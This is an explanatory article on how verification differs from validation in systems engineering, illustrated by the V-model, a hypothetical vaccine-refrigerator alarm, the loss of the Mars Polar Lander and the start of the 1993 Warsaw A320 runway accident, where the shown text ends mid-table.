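# Verification and validation in systems engineering, and the gap between them

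## What the two checks ask and where each sits in the V-model

Engineers verify and validate a system before anyone relies on it. Verification checks that a product meets its written specification. Validation checks that the product, in real use, meets the need of its stakeholders, the people it serves. Systems engineering, the discipline of designing large systems and fitting their parts together, keeps the two checks separate because a product can pass verification and fail validation. This can happen when the builders follow a specification that is wrong or rests on a false belief about the world. The distinction comes from aerospace and software, and it now also matters for medical devices, computer-checked mathematical proofs, and code written by AI agents.

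In NASA's systems engineering handbook, *Product Verification* poses the question "Was the end product realized right?" for verification and "Was the right end product realized?" for validation. Engineers or technicians run verification tests with instruments in a controlled setting and compare the results with the approved requirements. Validation tests involve typical users under realistic or simulated conditions, and the results are compared with the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system in service. NASA's *Product Validation* adds that verification provides objective evidence on every "shall" statement in the requirements document, whereas validation is for the benefit of customers and users.

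### Where the definitions conflict

Most engineers know the distinction through two questions from Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the defence contractor TRW: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. GlobalSpec's textbook extract *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* takes the questions from Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984) and applies both to requirements rather than to finished products. The titles of that paper and its forerunner, Boehm's *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979), fit this reading, because requirements and design specifications are documents that exist before there is a product to test. Engineers now mostly quote the questions when discussing finished products.

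A report from the National Academies Press traces "verification" to the Latin *veritas*, truth, and "validation" to *valere*, to be worth. Accordingly, verification checks whether software matches its specification, and validation checks whether the system meets its operational goals.

Early software standards departed from the Latin roots of the terms by defining validation as a check against requirements. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Lifecycle Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1983), written for US federal agencies, defined it as determining the correctness of the final program with respect to the software requirements. IEEE (1986), the professional body for electrical and computer engineers, did much the same in the first edition of its standard 1012. It defined validation as evaluating software at the end of development "to ensure compliance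 with software requirements", and verification as checking that the output of each phase fulfilled the requirements set in the phase before. Both activities are verification by the definitions given earlier, so a contractor at the time could truthfully report that software had been validated even if no user had ever tried it.

IEEE later changed its position. In the abstracts that IEEE (2025) lists for successive editions, the phrase "intended use and user needs" first appears in 1998 and remains in the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, published in August 2025. GlobalSpec reproduces part of the scope text from one of the later editions, which lists solving the right problem among the aims of validation and gives the use of "the proper system assumptions" as one example. Validation therefore includes checking whether the designers' assumptions are true.

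The international standards are closer to NASA's definition. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, an entry in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, collects several of their definitions. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288:2015, which covers the life cycle of systems, describes validation as the activities that build confidence that a system can accomplish its intended use, goals and objectives in its intended operational environment. ISO 9000:2015, on quality management, defines it more briefly as confirmation, through objective evidence, that the requirements for a specific intended use have been fulfilled. SEBoK's editors inserted "stakeholder" before "requirements" to clarify the definition. Without that insertion, a reader could easily think the ISO 9000 definition is close to IEEE's 1986 definition.

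A deeper disagreement is over what validation examines. In *Validation*, a presentation to the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Armstrong (2011) compared manuals and textbooks and found that the 2006 systems engineering manual of the US Federal Aviation Administration limits validation to assuring that the *requirements* are correct and complete. The manual covers checks of the finished product, which others call validation, elsewhere under different names. By contrast, a guide from the US health department uses the word for a product's conformity with client requirements. Textbooks also differ. In Blanchard and Fabrycky, the system must meet all requirements that the customer initially specified, while in Kossiakoff and Sweet it must meet the customer's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. Two engineers can therefore agree that a system needs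 validating and then do entirely different work. Armstrong also reported that, in appraisals of companies, staff said they did not do validation because the customer did.

In *A Day in the Life of a Verification Requirement* (2010), Northrop Grumman engineers Scukanec and van Gaasbeek clear up most of this with a grid that applies verification and validation separately to the requirements and to the product.

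| | Requirements | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Are they well made, for instance correct and complete? | Is there objective evidence that the product satisfies them? |
| Validation | Do they represent what the customer needs? | Does it satisfy that need with representative operators in a representative environment? |

INCOSE's *Verification and Validation in Context*, a diagram derived from a 2017 paper by Ryan and Wheatcraft, extends the idea by applying both checks to the statement of needs, the requirements, the design and the finished system. It is most useful to reserve the unqualified terms "verification" and "validation" for the product column, and to use *requirements validation* for checking, before anyone builds anything, that the written requirements express the need and that their assumptions hold. In these terms, the FAA's "validation" is roughly requirements validation,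 and the IEEE's 1986 "validation" is verification of the whole system.

Verifying a requirement is a narrower task than validating one, and people confuse the two. According to SEBoK's *System Verification*, it means checking the drafting: whether the requirement is unambiguous, feasible, consistent with the rest and verifiable. "The Product shall be user-friendly", one of Scukanec and van Gaasbeek's bad examples, fails because no agreed measurement could show whether a product meets it. Armstrong describes a subtler case. In a supposed validation of a maximum delivery time for messages, the discussion turned to a possible conflict with another requirement, which allowed the system to lose some percentage of its data, because a lost message has an infinite delivery time. The conflict was worth raising, but nobody considered whether the specified time made any difference to operations, so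 the requirement was not validated.

### Down and up the V

The V-model is a V-shaped diagram of development. Engineers break a need down into increasingly detailed specifications on the left arm, then build the parts at the bottom. On the right arm, they assemble the parts and check each level against its counterpart on the left.

A hypothetical temperature alarm for a hospital ward's vaccine refrigerator illustrates the model. The stakeholder need, N, is at the top left of the V and exists whether or not anyone has written it down. In this example, the ward wants no patient to receive a dose spoiled by bad storage.

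The engineers talk to the ward and write requirements, R, which state what should be true in the world once the alarm is in use. Suppose R is that whenever the vaccines have been warmer than 8 °C for ten minutes, a nurse on duty knows it within two more minutes. The alarm cannot ensure this alone, because it doesn't control where nurses are or what they understand. So the engineers derive a specification, S, which covers only what the product must do. Under S, once the sensor has read above 7.5 °C for ten minutes, the alarm shall sound a tone of 75 decibels, measured at three metres, within one minute, and shall keep sounding until someone presses the button. The threshold in S is half a degree lower in case the air around the sensor is slightly cooler than the vaccines. Many projects file R and S together under "system requirements", which hides the step from one to the other.

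The derived requirements are one level down. Engineers work them out from a higher-level requirement and assign each to a part of the system. The sensor board shall send a reading every 30 seconds. The firmware, the program inside the alarm, shall start a clock at the first reading above 7.5 °C, clear it at any reading at or below that figure, and signal the sounder when the clock reaches ten minutes. The sounder shall reach 75 decibels within five seconds of the signal. A warm spell may begin just after a reading, so the clock can start up to 30 seconds late, and the sounder may take another five. At worst the tone comes 35 seconds after the ten minutes are up, which is within the 60 seconds that S allows.

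It is good practice to make these figures traceable, which means recording links from each derived requirement up to its source and down to the test that checks it. If the hospital later cuts the minute in S to 20 seconds, engineers can follow the links to the 30-second reading interval, which is now too long.

With the parts built, the work turns upward.

| Level | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|
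| Need | N, the ward's need | Validation in use: the ward's own nurses work with the alarm for a month, nights included |
| System | S, the specification of the whole alarm | System verification: a technician warms a complete unit in a climate chamber, times the tone and measures its loudness |
| Connections | The design for how the parts exchange signals | Integration test: real sensor board, firmware and sounder run together on a bench |
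| Parts | Derived requirements | Unit test: the programmer feeds the firmware a file of invented readings and watches the clock |

The lower levels of testing catch different faults. According to the National Bureau of Standards, programmers run unit tests on the individual modules they wrote, looking for typographic, syntactic and logical errors. Integration tests check the links between modules and the functions that several modules perform together. In the alarm, the firmware might expect tenths of a degree while the sensor board sends whole degrees, and both parts would still pass their unit tests. System tests examine the whole, sometimes in a simulated operating environment. These tests are all verification, and the team learns whether the alarm helps the ward only during validation, at the top of the right arm.

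Validation also belongs on the left arm, long before that month on the ward. An engineer who takes the draft of R to the head nurse may learn that restocking keeps the refrigerator door open for a quarter of an hour every Monday. The alarm would sound each time, and the staff would learn to ignore it. Changing R at this stage takes one conversation. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) puts validation on both arms of its V for software. People compare the system specification with actual needs, and later compare the delivered product with them. NASA likewise wants software teams to define requirements that describe the need accurately before the main planning and building begin, with validation as one way to make sure they do.

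The diagram's origin is uncertain. Kneuper's German history of the model, *Die geschichtliche Entwicklung des V-Modells* (2018), credits Boehm with introducing the V-shaped software process in 1979. An appendix published by O'Reilly says the diagram probably began in the 1960s, though there is no public citation to prove it, and suggests that several groups arrived at the shape independently. In 1991 Kevin Forsberg and Harold Mooz introduced the version that became standard in systems engineering. SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2024) quotes their description of a V that starts with user needs at the upper left and ends with a "User-validated system" at the upper right. Germany developed its own V-Modell for defence projects at about the same time and later adopted it for the civil service.

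### Four methods of verification

NASA recognises four ways to verify a requirement. *Test* means using the product under controlled conditions to obtain detailed data, and it costs the most. *Analysis* means predicting compliance from mathematical models, simulations or data on lower-level parts, generally when no finished product is available. *Inspection* means examining the product visually. *Demonstration* means using the product to show that it can do what the requirement specifies, without detailed measurement.

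The climate chamber check is a test. If S also required the alarm to survive a two-day power cut, an engineer could check that by analysis, using the battery's capacity and the current the circuit draws. Inspection is enough to establish that the button has a label, and a nurse silencing the tone with a gloved hand is a demonstration. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek insist that the plan must do more than name the method. It must also specify the objective, the environment, any special conditions and the result that counts as success. In one of their aircraft examples, mechanics must be able to replace each unit without removing any other item or moving a cable, and the corresponding verification requirement is to demonstrate every such replacement on the aircraft itself.

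Validation uses the same four methods, and NASA's examples show how little the activity can change. In the example of inspection for verification, someone looks at a safety pin to see whether it has a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight". The validation example uses the same pin and flag but replaces the word "requirement" with "expectation". The demonstration examples differ more. For verification, a pilot in a mock-up cockpit shows that all the controls are within reach. For validation, a pilot performs flight tasks there to show that the controls are readable in low light. The two checks differ in the standard of comparison and the realism of the conditions, neither of which can be identified from the engineer's choice of method.

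Some related terms are also easy to confuse. NASA uses *qualification* only for the part of verification that checks the design at the extremes of its expected environment. *Acceptance* is a smaller set of checks on every manufactured unit, mainly to catch bad workmanship, and *certification* is an audit of the accumulated evidence. A manufacturer of refrigerator alarms would verify and qualify the design once, then give each alarm a short acceptance test.

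### The relation between product, specification and world

The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the step from S to R a logical form in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Their point was that a specification never secures a requirement by itself. It needs help from facts about the world. Let W stand for the environment assumptions, everything the designers take to be true of the world, including its users, when they derive S from R. (Zave and Jackson used the letter K, for domain knowledge.) Let P be the product, and read the sign ⊨ as "guarantees". Two statements then carry the engineering case:

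P ⊨ S

S ∧ W ⊨ R

The upper line is the claim that verification supports, namely that the product does only what the specification allows. The lower line is the design argument that if the product meets S and the world is as W describes it, then R comes true.

For the alarm, W contains at least three assumptions: the sensor's reading stays within half a degree of the vaccines' temperature, a nurse is within earshot at every hour, and a nurse who hears the tone understands it in less than a minute. Suppose the vaccines stay above 8 °C for ten minutes. The first assumption implies that the sensor reads above 7.5 °C throughout, so the tone starts within a minute, by S. The other two assumptions imply that a nurse on duty hears and understands it before the second minute is over, which is what R requires. If any of the three assumptions does not hold, the argument fails, although nothing about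 the product has changed.

Together, the lines give P ∧ W ⊨ R, meaning that the product satisfies the requirement in the assumed world. This does not guarantee that the product meets the need, which also requires that W be true of the actual ward and that R express N. Verification only checks the product against its specification, so validation must establish both of these conditions.

The design argument can also be logically invalid. If the engineers had set the threshold in S at 8 °C, the alarm would have stayed silent with the vaccines at 8.3 °C and the sensor reading 7.9 °C, even though every assumption was true and the product met its specification. Reviewers can find such an error from the documents alone. They should also check that S and W do not contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the argument would prove R without giving any reason to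 believe it.

Beyond faulty logic, there are three places where a system with a tidy file of test reports can still let its users down.

The **requirement gap** is the difference between the written requirements (R) and the stakeholder need (N). Many vaccines spoil when they freeze. The ward wants no spoiled doses, but R covers only overheating, so a refrigerator can drift to −2 °C and ruin the stock without setting off the alarm, even though the alarm meets S, the assumptions in W are true, and R is satisfied. In a passage on systems that pass verification but fail validation, NASA recommends developing a solid concept of operations early in the project and talking often with stakeholders, which help to identify operating scenarios and key needs. Both practices address the requirement gap.

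The **model gap** is the difference between the designers' model of the environment and the real environment. If the ward moves its refrigerator into a storeroom that is locked at night, the assumption about earshot becomes false, and nobody hears the tone even if it is perfectly specified. Reuse opens the gap especially easily because W changes while P and S stay the same. NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization* warns engineers against relying on a reused product's "pedigree" in a different system. Earlier evidence counts only if the documents show that the product passed against equivalent requirements, including environments. Analysts have applied the same relation to aircraft accidents in which the software did what its specification required.

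The **evaluation gap** is the difference, within verification, between passing the tests and meeting the specification in every case it covers. P ⊨ S is a claim about all possible behaviour, but tests sample only some of it. Suppose the alarm's firmware counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which overflows and returns to zero after about 49.7 days. A warm spell that straddles the overflow might never register as ten minutes long, and a two-week test campaign would not reveal the fault. Pezzè and Young make the general point with a program that only adds two 32-bit integers. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so testing them all at one nanosecond each would take nearly 600 years. (They print 30,000 years because of a power-of-ten error, but exhaustive testing is still impractical.) They call testing an "optimistic" technique because it may accept a faulty program.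 Some automated analyses err the other way, rejecting correct programs and raising many false alarms. The evaluation gap grows if the builders know the tests in advance and work towards them instead of towards S.

One gap can hide another. The engineers who assume that a nurse is always within earshot often also plan the tests, so they put the decibel meter three metres from the alarm, where they imagine the nurse to be. More tests of the same design would narrow the evaluation gap but not the model gap.

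### Whether validation collapses into verification

A sceptic may doubt that verification and validation are two different checks. If the ward wrote down its need in full, that document would be a specification, and comparing the product with it would be verification. On this view, a check is called "validation" only because the need was not fully written down.

Official practice partly supports the sceptic. NASA lists "baselined stakeholder expectations", a written set under formal control, among the inputs to validation, and wants teams to show conformance to each one. SEBoK explains the ISO 9000 definition of validation as satisfying customer and user needs "as stated and agreed". A team that checks a product against such a list in the laboratory has carried out a second verification against a higher-level document, even if it titles its report "validation".

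For Pezzè and Young, verification always compares two descriptions, whereas validation compares a description, or a running system, with actual needs. Suppose the ward writes down its need in a document, N′. Like R, N′ is a description, so checking the product against it is verification. But someone still has to judge whether N′ captures what the ward wants, and the same would be true of any further document, N″. Eventually a person who knows the ward has to look at a document or a product and judge whether it meets the ward's needs. Pezzè and Young accept that validation involves human judgement, with room for misunderstanding and disagreement, while a specification should be precise enough to leave none.

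Writing things down does shrink the part that needs judgement, as an example from Pezzè and Young shows. A computer cannot check the rule that every significant term in a requirements document must appear in its glossary, because significance is a matter of opinion. Pezzè and Young therefore split the check into two steps. The document's writers use their judgement to mark each significant term in a special style, and a program then confirms that every marked term has a glossary entry. The remaining judgement is smaller and easier to inspect, but if a writer fails to mark an important term, the program will not detect the omission.

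The assumptions in W give a second reason to keep validation separate. Even a flawless N′ would not show that a nurse is within earshot at three in the morning. Somebody has to observe the ward or try the alarm there. The sceptic is right about how some organisations carry out validation, but that is a reason to do it in the real setting with real users.

### Whether the V-model leaves validation too late

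The other common complaint is that validation comes too late. In Forsberg and Mooz's V, the user-validated system appears last, at the end of the right arm, when the money has been spent. If the ward discovers in its trial month that the alarm doesn't respond to freezing, the manufacturer has to reopen R, S, the firmware and every test that depends on them. NASA acknowledges that re-engineering costs less the earlier a team discovers the need for it, and that a product that fails validation late can cause the whole project to fail. Sequential development was also causing official concern in the 1980s. Boehm's *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* cites a 1987 report on military software by a US Defense Science Board task force, which worried that traditional process models were discouraging prototypes.

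Defenders of the V-model reply that the complaint misreads the diagram as a schedule. SEBoK's *Sequential Development Approach* presents the V as an extension of the waterfall model, in which each phase follows the last, and as a response to this very concern, that finding defects and mismatched requirements late is expensive. In *Vee Life Cycle Model*, Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues describe a vertical two-headed arrow on the diagram that represents, among other things, continuous validation with users throughout development. They also include a review before detailed design starts, where the team verifies and validates the system requirements. Pezzè and Young say explicitly that their version of the figure does not prescribe a sequence. NASA verifies and validates paper studies, models and simulations early in the life cycle, then hardware and software as the system matures.

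Early validation can require very few resources. In 1983 the National Bureau of Standards recommended drafting the users' manual during the requirements phase, as an excellent way to make sure that users and developers share the same view of the system. For the refrigerator alarm, an engineer could run a validation test of W without any product by standing a telephone on the refrigerator at three in the morning, playing a 75-decibel tone and counting the minutes until somebody comes.

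The defenders' case is stronger about the model itself than about what engineers do with it. Armstrong asked students in a systems engineering class to identify validation risks and early remedies. Most named technical risks to meeting the specification and proposed extra testing or larger design margins. Few suggested visiting the site or giving a user a prototype. Armstrong wondered whether this came from a natural tendency to concentrate on the target, in this case the specification. An arrow on a diagram does little to counter that tendency unless the plan gives someone the time and the duty to visit the ward.

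Under any process model, early checks can miss problems that develop over time. One night with a prototype on the ward can't show what happens as staff turn over, refrigerators move, and nurses get used to a sound they hear every week. Some false assumptions in W come to light only after months of use, and others were true when the engineers made them but no longer are. INCOSE's diagram allows for this with a further validation after development, under the question "Do we still have the right system?"

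## Mars Polar Lander: a need lost between system and software requirements

NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 to study the climate near the planet's south pole. On 3 December it turned to the attitude for entering the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth. The signal stopped as planned but never returned. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board traced the probable cause to software that shut down the landing engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up. The software apparently met its own requirements, but they omitted a sentence from the system requirements that might have saved the lander.

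### From leg deployment to engine shutdown

The lander was designed to descend by parachute and then on its engines. Its three legs, folded for the flight, swung out at about 1,500 metres while the parachute was still attached. Each leg carried a Hall effect sensor, which would signal touchdown when the ground pushed on the foot and moved a magnet and the sensor relative to each other. The engines then had to stop within 50 milliseconds or they might tip the lander over, so the software was designed to shut them down as soon as any one leg signalled contact.

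The jolt of the legs unfolding could also trip the sensors. In ground tests on the lander's own legs and on a development model, JPL found false signals with mean durations of 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never produce two positive readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. For signals between those lengths, the result depended on when the readings fell. If the timing were random, a 16-millisecond signal would register as a touchdown 60% of the time.

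After the loss, engineers twice deployed the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The false touchdown signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first run and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second. By JPL's analysis, one leg in the first run and two in the second would have registered a touchdown, and a single leg was enough to stop the engines.

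A false touchdown at 1,500 metres did no immediate harm, because the software could not yet act on it. The trouble was that the software stored it:

1. Well before entry, the program starts and sets a "touchdown" flag for each leg to false.
2. The legs deploy. On at least one of them, two positive readings in a row set the flag to true.
3. The jolt dies away and the sensor correctly reads "no touchdown" again, but no line of code sets the flag back to false.
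4. About a minute later, the radar measures an altitude of 40 metres. The program now tests the sensors. Any that reads "touchdown" twice in a row at this height must be faulty, so the program will ignore it. The sensor that misfired earlier is reading correctly and passes.
5. The program enables engine shutdown, finds a true flag from a healthy sensor, and stops the engines.

At 40 metres the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. With the engines off, it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the intended speed.

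A sensor that was permanently stuck on would have been safer than a working one, because it would have failed the test at 40 metres and the lander would have relied on the other two. The fix for the 2001 lander was one line of code that sets the flag to false each time before the program compares the latest two readings.

### The missing sentence

A September 1996 change document contained three system-level requirements for touchdown sensing. Engineers derived the software requirements from them. The first two rows of the comparison below come from a single numbered system requirement.

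| System requirement | Software requirement |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry to keep the processor's load constant | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing. Be able to check the touchdown state whether or not touchdown events are enabled |
| Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40) | None |
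| Test each sensor before using its data, and leave a failed one out of the decision to stop the engines | On enabling touchdown events, mark as bad any sensor that shows touchdown on two consecutive readings |
| Base touchdown on two successive readings of one sensor | Generate the landing event from two consecutive touchdown readings of any one good sensor |

The right-hand column omits the condition that "the use of the touchdown sensor data shall not begin" until the lander reaches the stated height. Without that condition, the fatal sequence complies with the column. The readings during leg deployment were consecutive and came from one sensor, and that sensor was "good" by the only test in the document. In the notation introduced earlier, the product P met S, if S is the specification the programmers had.

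The purpose of the height limit had disappeared even earlier. According to JPL, the limit was there to protect against failed sensors and transients (momentary false signals), but the system requirement mentioned neither danger, so anyone working from it had no stated reason to distrust the sensor readings. The requirement did explain why the sensors should be read long before landing. Sudden changes in processor load had caused problems on other missions, so the engineers wanted to keep the load constant.

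That omission matters because the height limit can be read in two ways. "Use" might mean acting on the data or letting it affect the decision at all. The code complied with the narrower meaning, since it would not stop the engines above 40 metres. Only the broader meaning forbids storing a reading at 1,500 metres and acting on it a minute later. Even if the sentence had reached the programmers intact, they could have written the same code in good faith. JPL concludes only that the omission "may have led" them to let the flag be set early. An added clause explaining that leg deployment can trip the sensors would have left much less room for error.

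The omission also changed what the designers had to assume. The requirement R is that the engines keep running until the lander is on the ground and then stop within 50 milliseconds. If S, broadly understood, includes the height limit, the environment assumptions W need only include that the sensors behave properly over the last 40 metres. Without the limit, W must also include that the sensors give no false touchdown signal at any time after the readings begin, including during leg deployment. Nobody seems to have written down that assumption, and the project's own tests contradicted it.

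### Who knew about the false signal

JPL's account is not quite consistent about who knew how the sensors behaved at leg deployment. JPL writes in one passage that the behaviour "was understood" and in another that the software designers and systems engineers were unaware of it. Both can be true if only the mechanical engineers knew, as the dates suggest. A leg deployment test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but two weeks later reviewers went through the touchdown code line by line without considering it. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signal, did not attend the review.

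JPL suspects that the mechanical staff did not pass on their result in time. It adds that a systems engineer who heard of it might have thought the height limit had already solved the problem. The system requirements would have supported that belief, but the software requirements no longer contained the limit.

The project also had too few people to catch such errors. JPL had asked for a lander at about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier low-budget mission. Much of the development staff at the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, worked 60-hour weeks, and many key technical areas had only one person. The board blamed these conditions for a breakdown in communication between groups.

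### Why the tests did not reveal it

The programmers' unit tests checked the stated software requirements, which did not include the height limit, so no unit test covered it. The engineers did test a sensor that was stuck on, and gained some confidence in the design when the software correctly ignored it and used the others' signals to land. They could have written many more tests from the same document without ever simulating a sensor that misfires briefly and recovers. JPL found that the height limit was also missing from the requirements for system testing, so nobody tested it at that level either.

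A test with real legs could have revealed the problem even without the documents. On 4 June 1998, technicians deployed the legs on the spacecraft with the touchdown code running. The software detected nothing, even when they pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, because an error in a wiring drawing had led to incorrectly wired sensors. The technicians rewired the sensors and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the software registered a touchdown. But they did not repeat the leg deployment, so they did not see how the software would respond to the jolt with the sensors working. JPL judged that repeating the deployment "might have detected" the fault. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) recommends rerunning a test after any such correction unless there is a clear reason not to.

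JPL later graded the checks on each function needed for landing. It rated those on leg deployment, the legs and the lander's drop test as adequate, but not those on the touchdown sensing system. The parts had good test records, but the fault lay in how one part's behaviour affected another a minute later.

JPL had one more opportunity to catch the error after NASA lost the lander's companion spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. It assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. They used a fault tree, which starts from a disaster and works back through the events that could cause it. Because the method does not start from the requirements, it can reveal a danger that the requirements omit, and the team did identify a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. After Lockheed Martin described the software's design and testing,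 the team had no concerns. Its final report is dated 1 December 1999, two days before the landing.

The experts had asked the right question but accepted a description of the software's intended behaviour as the answer. JPL found that the software "did not behave in the manner intended", which such a description could not reveal. A simple test would have been to signal a touchdown at high altitude, withdraw the signal, continue to 40 metres and see whether the engines stayed on. An engineer working on the 2001 lander eventually ran much the same test by accident. He pressed the touchdown button too early, released it when he noticed, and was surprised when the software later shut down the engines prematurely.

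### How certain the cause is

No flight data confirm any of this. To save money, the project had decided not to send data during the descent, because the data would not directly help the lander to land. The board found "compelling evidence" for premature shutdown but judged six other failures plausible, among them loss of control, an unsurvivable landing site and a heatshield damaged by a tiny meteoroid. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board's chairman, Casani (2000), repeated that other causes could not be ruled out. According to NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), nobody can know whether the lander reached powered descent, but if it did, the engines almost certainly shut down early.

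It is uncertain what destroyed the lander, but the code and the ground tests establish that the software would stop the engines after a long enough false signal. Even if something else destroyed the lander first, it had a fatal defect that its checks had not found.

### What failed at each level of the V

Everyone agreed on the stakeholder need, which was for the lander to arrive gently and in one piece. At the system level, the height limit was sound, but the requirement didn't give the reason for it. This was a weakness in requirements validation that the team had an opportunity to correct when the leg test of June 1997 showed how the sensors behaved. The clearest failure was one level down, where the software requirements omitted part of the system-level text from which engineers had derived them. Somebody needed to compare the two documents for completeness, which is verification of the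 requirements. The omission created a requirement gap partway down the left arm. It also created a model gap, because the software now depended on a false assumption about the sensors.

It is harder to say whether the code itself was at fault. NASA's assessment team names inadequate software design and inadequate system testing as the underlying cause. The criticism of the design is fair, because a cautious programmer would be unlikely to let a minute-old reading trigger an irreversible action. But the code met S, so it still passes verification.

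On the right arm, the unit tests compared the code with a document that was already defective. System testing should have checked against the higher-level requirements, but its list of them omitted the height limit, and faulty wiring spoiled the one physical test that might have exposed the problem anyway. The lander could not be validated in real use until it reached Mars. The nearest substitute on Earth was to run the whole sequence, from leg deployment to touchdown, on the lander in its flight configuration. JPL found that the team had never tested the touchdown software in that configuration.

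A traceability link from the first system requirement to its software counterpart would have appeared complete, because most of that requirement did have a counterpart. The missing sentence, which set the height limit, shared a number with the sentences on sampling. A link shows that a lower-level requirement exists, but someone still has to read both texts to check that the meaning is preserved. If the height limit had been numbered separately, an automatic check could have flagged it as having no software requirement and no test. JPL's investigators did something similar by hand when they set the two lists side by side, which makes the omission easy to see.

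Even a perfect set of links would not have explained the limit. A programmer could have linked the requirement to code that only blocked engine shutdown above 40 metres, and a tester could have linked it to a test confirming that the engines stayed on at 41 metres, but the lander would still have crashed. To choose the right test, the tester has to know that a false signal may come early and then vanish. JPL's recommendation to document the characteristics of every hardware input in the system requirements is therefore more useful here than adding links.

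### Sorting failures by the task that failed

Engineers often use the loss as a teaching case. In *Requirements development, verification, and validation exhibited in famous failures*, Bahill and Henderson (2005) distinguish five tasks: developing requirements, verifying requirements, validating requirements, verifying the system and validating the system. They then assess which tasks were done well or badly in 23 famous projects. They cite the Titanic and IBM's PCjr home computer as examples of poor requirements work, and find too little verification of requirements in the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. The 23 cases also include New Coke and the Vietnam War.

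The Mars Polar Lander is on the list, but its failure is difficult to assign to one task. The omitted sentence points to requirements development, the failure to notice the omission to requirements verification, and the unrepeated leg test to system verification. Armstrong uses Bahill and Henderson's cases in his classes and adds a column for integration. His *Famous Failures Revisited* (2019) lists the lander under two headings, once for a "valid input but at wrong time" and once for the missing retest of the full sequence.

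The official accounts also differ in emphasis. Casani told Congress that the software was "not properly implemented", which sounds like a programming error. NASA's assessment team pointed out that there was no software requirement to clear false signals, and NASA later faulted both the software requirements and the test plans in its lesson learned. These accounts are compatible, but someone compiling statistics could categorize the loss differently depending on which one they read.

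Johnson and Holloway warn against this kind of sorting in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*. They argue that although good requirements help software serve its purpose, it does not follow that every software failure is a requirements failure. In hindsight, it seems that somebody must have failed to capture a requirement, since engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it. Almost any accident can be described this way, because one can always write the missing requirement afterwards.

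Johnson and Holloway also show how much the totals depend on the categories. One analysis of more than 1,000 bug reports attributed 24% to requirements, while another of more than 16,000 attributed only 8%. They point to the classification schemes, which had nine main categories in the first analysis and several dozen in the second, and doubt that the projects in the second group were so much better at requirements. In their own example, an electronic controller shut down an airliner's engine in flight after both of the controller's channels failed. One channel had a memory fault, which could count as a requirements problem, a design problem or a failure to verify the design against an earlier requirement. Concentrating on that fault could also distract investigators from the cracked solder joints in the other channel.

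This criticism applies less to the Mars Polar Lander than to most cases. The height limit appears in one document but not the other, and both were written before the launch, so the omission can be established without knowing what happened on Mars. Hindsight does affect analysts' judgment of how much the omission mattered. Other sentences may have been lost at the same step without causing harm, and nobody looked for them. Bahill and Henderson's sorting therefore works well for its stated purpose, teaching engineers the difference between the tasks, but counting its entries cannot show how often each task fails in ordinary projects.

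## Two airliners that behaved as specified

The Mars Polar Lander's programmers worked from a document that was missing a sentence, but airliners have also crashed when the specification was intact and the system followed it. The weakness in these cases was in W, the designers' assumptions about the world. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 touched down on a wet runway, and its spoilers and reverse thrust stayed locked for nine seconds because the sensor signals did not yet meet the system's criteria for a landing. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an automatic function repeatedly pushed their noses down and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

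### Nine seconds on a wet runway

Lufthansa flight 2904 left Frankfurt for Warsaw on 14 September 1993 with 64 passengers and six crew. It landed in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One passenger and the captain in the right-hand seat died. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw.

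An A320 has three ways to slow down after landing. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels. Reverse thrust turns part of the engines' airflow forwards. The wheel brakes do the rest, if the tyres grip. Spoilers or reverse thrust in the air could bring an aircraft down, so the A320's systems blocked both until certain "on ground" conditions held:

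- The ground spoilers, once selected, extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. They also extended if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).
- The reversers, once selected, deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed. Wheel speed did not count.

The crew could not override either condition. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, based on wheel speed alone. The Main Commission describes the speed threshold for that condition in one place as a fraction of a computed reference speed and elsewhere as 72 knots.

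The flight recorder gives the sequence on the 2,800-metre runway.

| Time (UTC) | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches down |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Reverse levers at full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear registers touchdown |
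| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Full reverse thrust |
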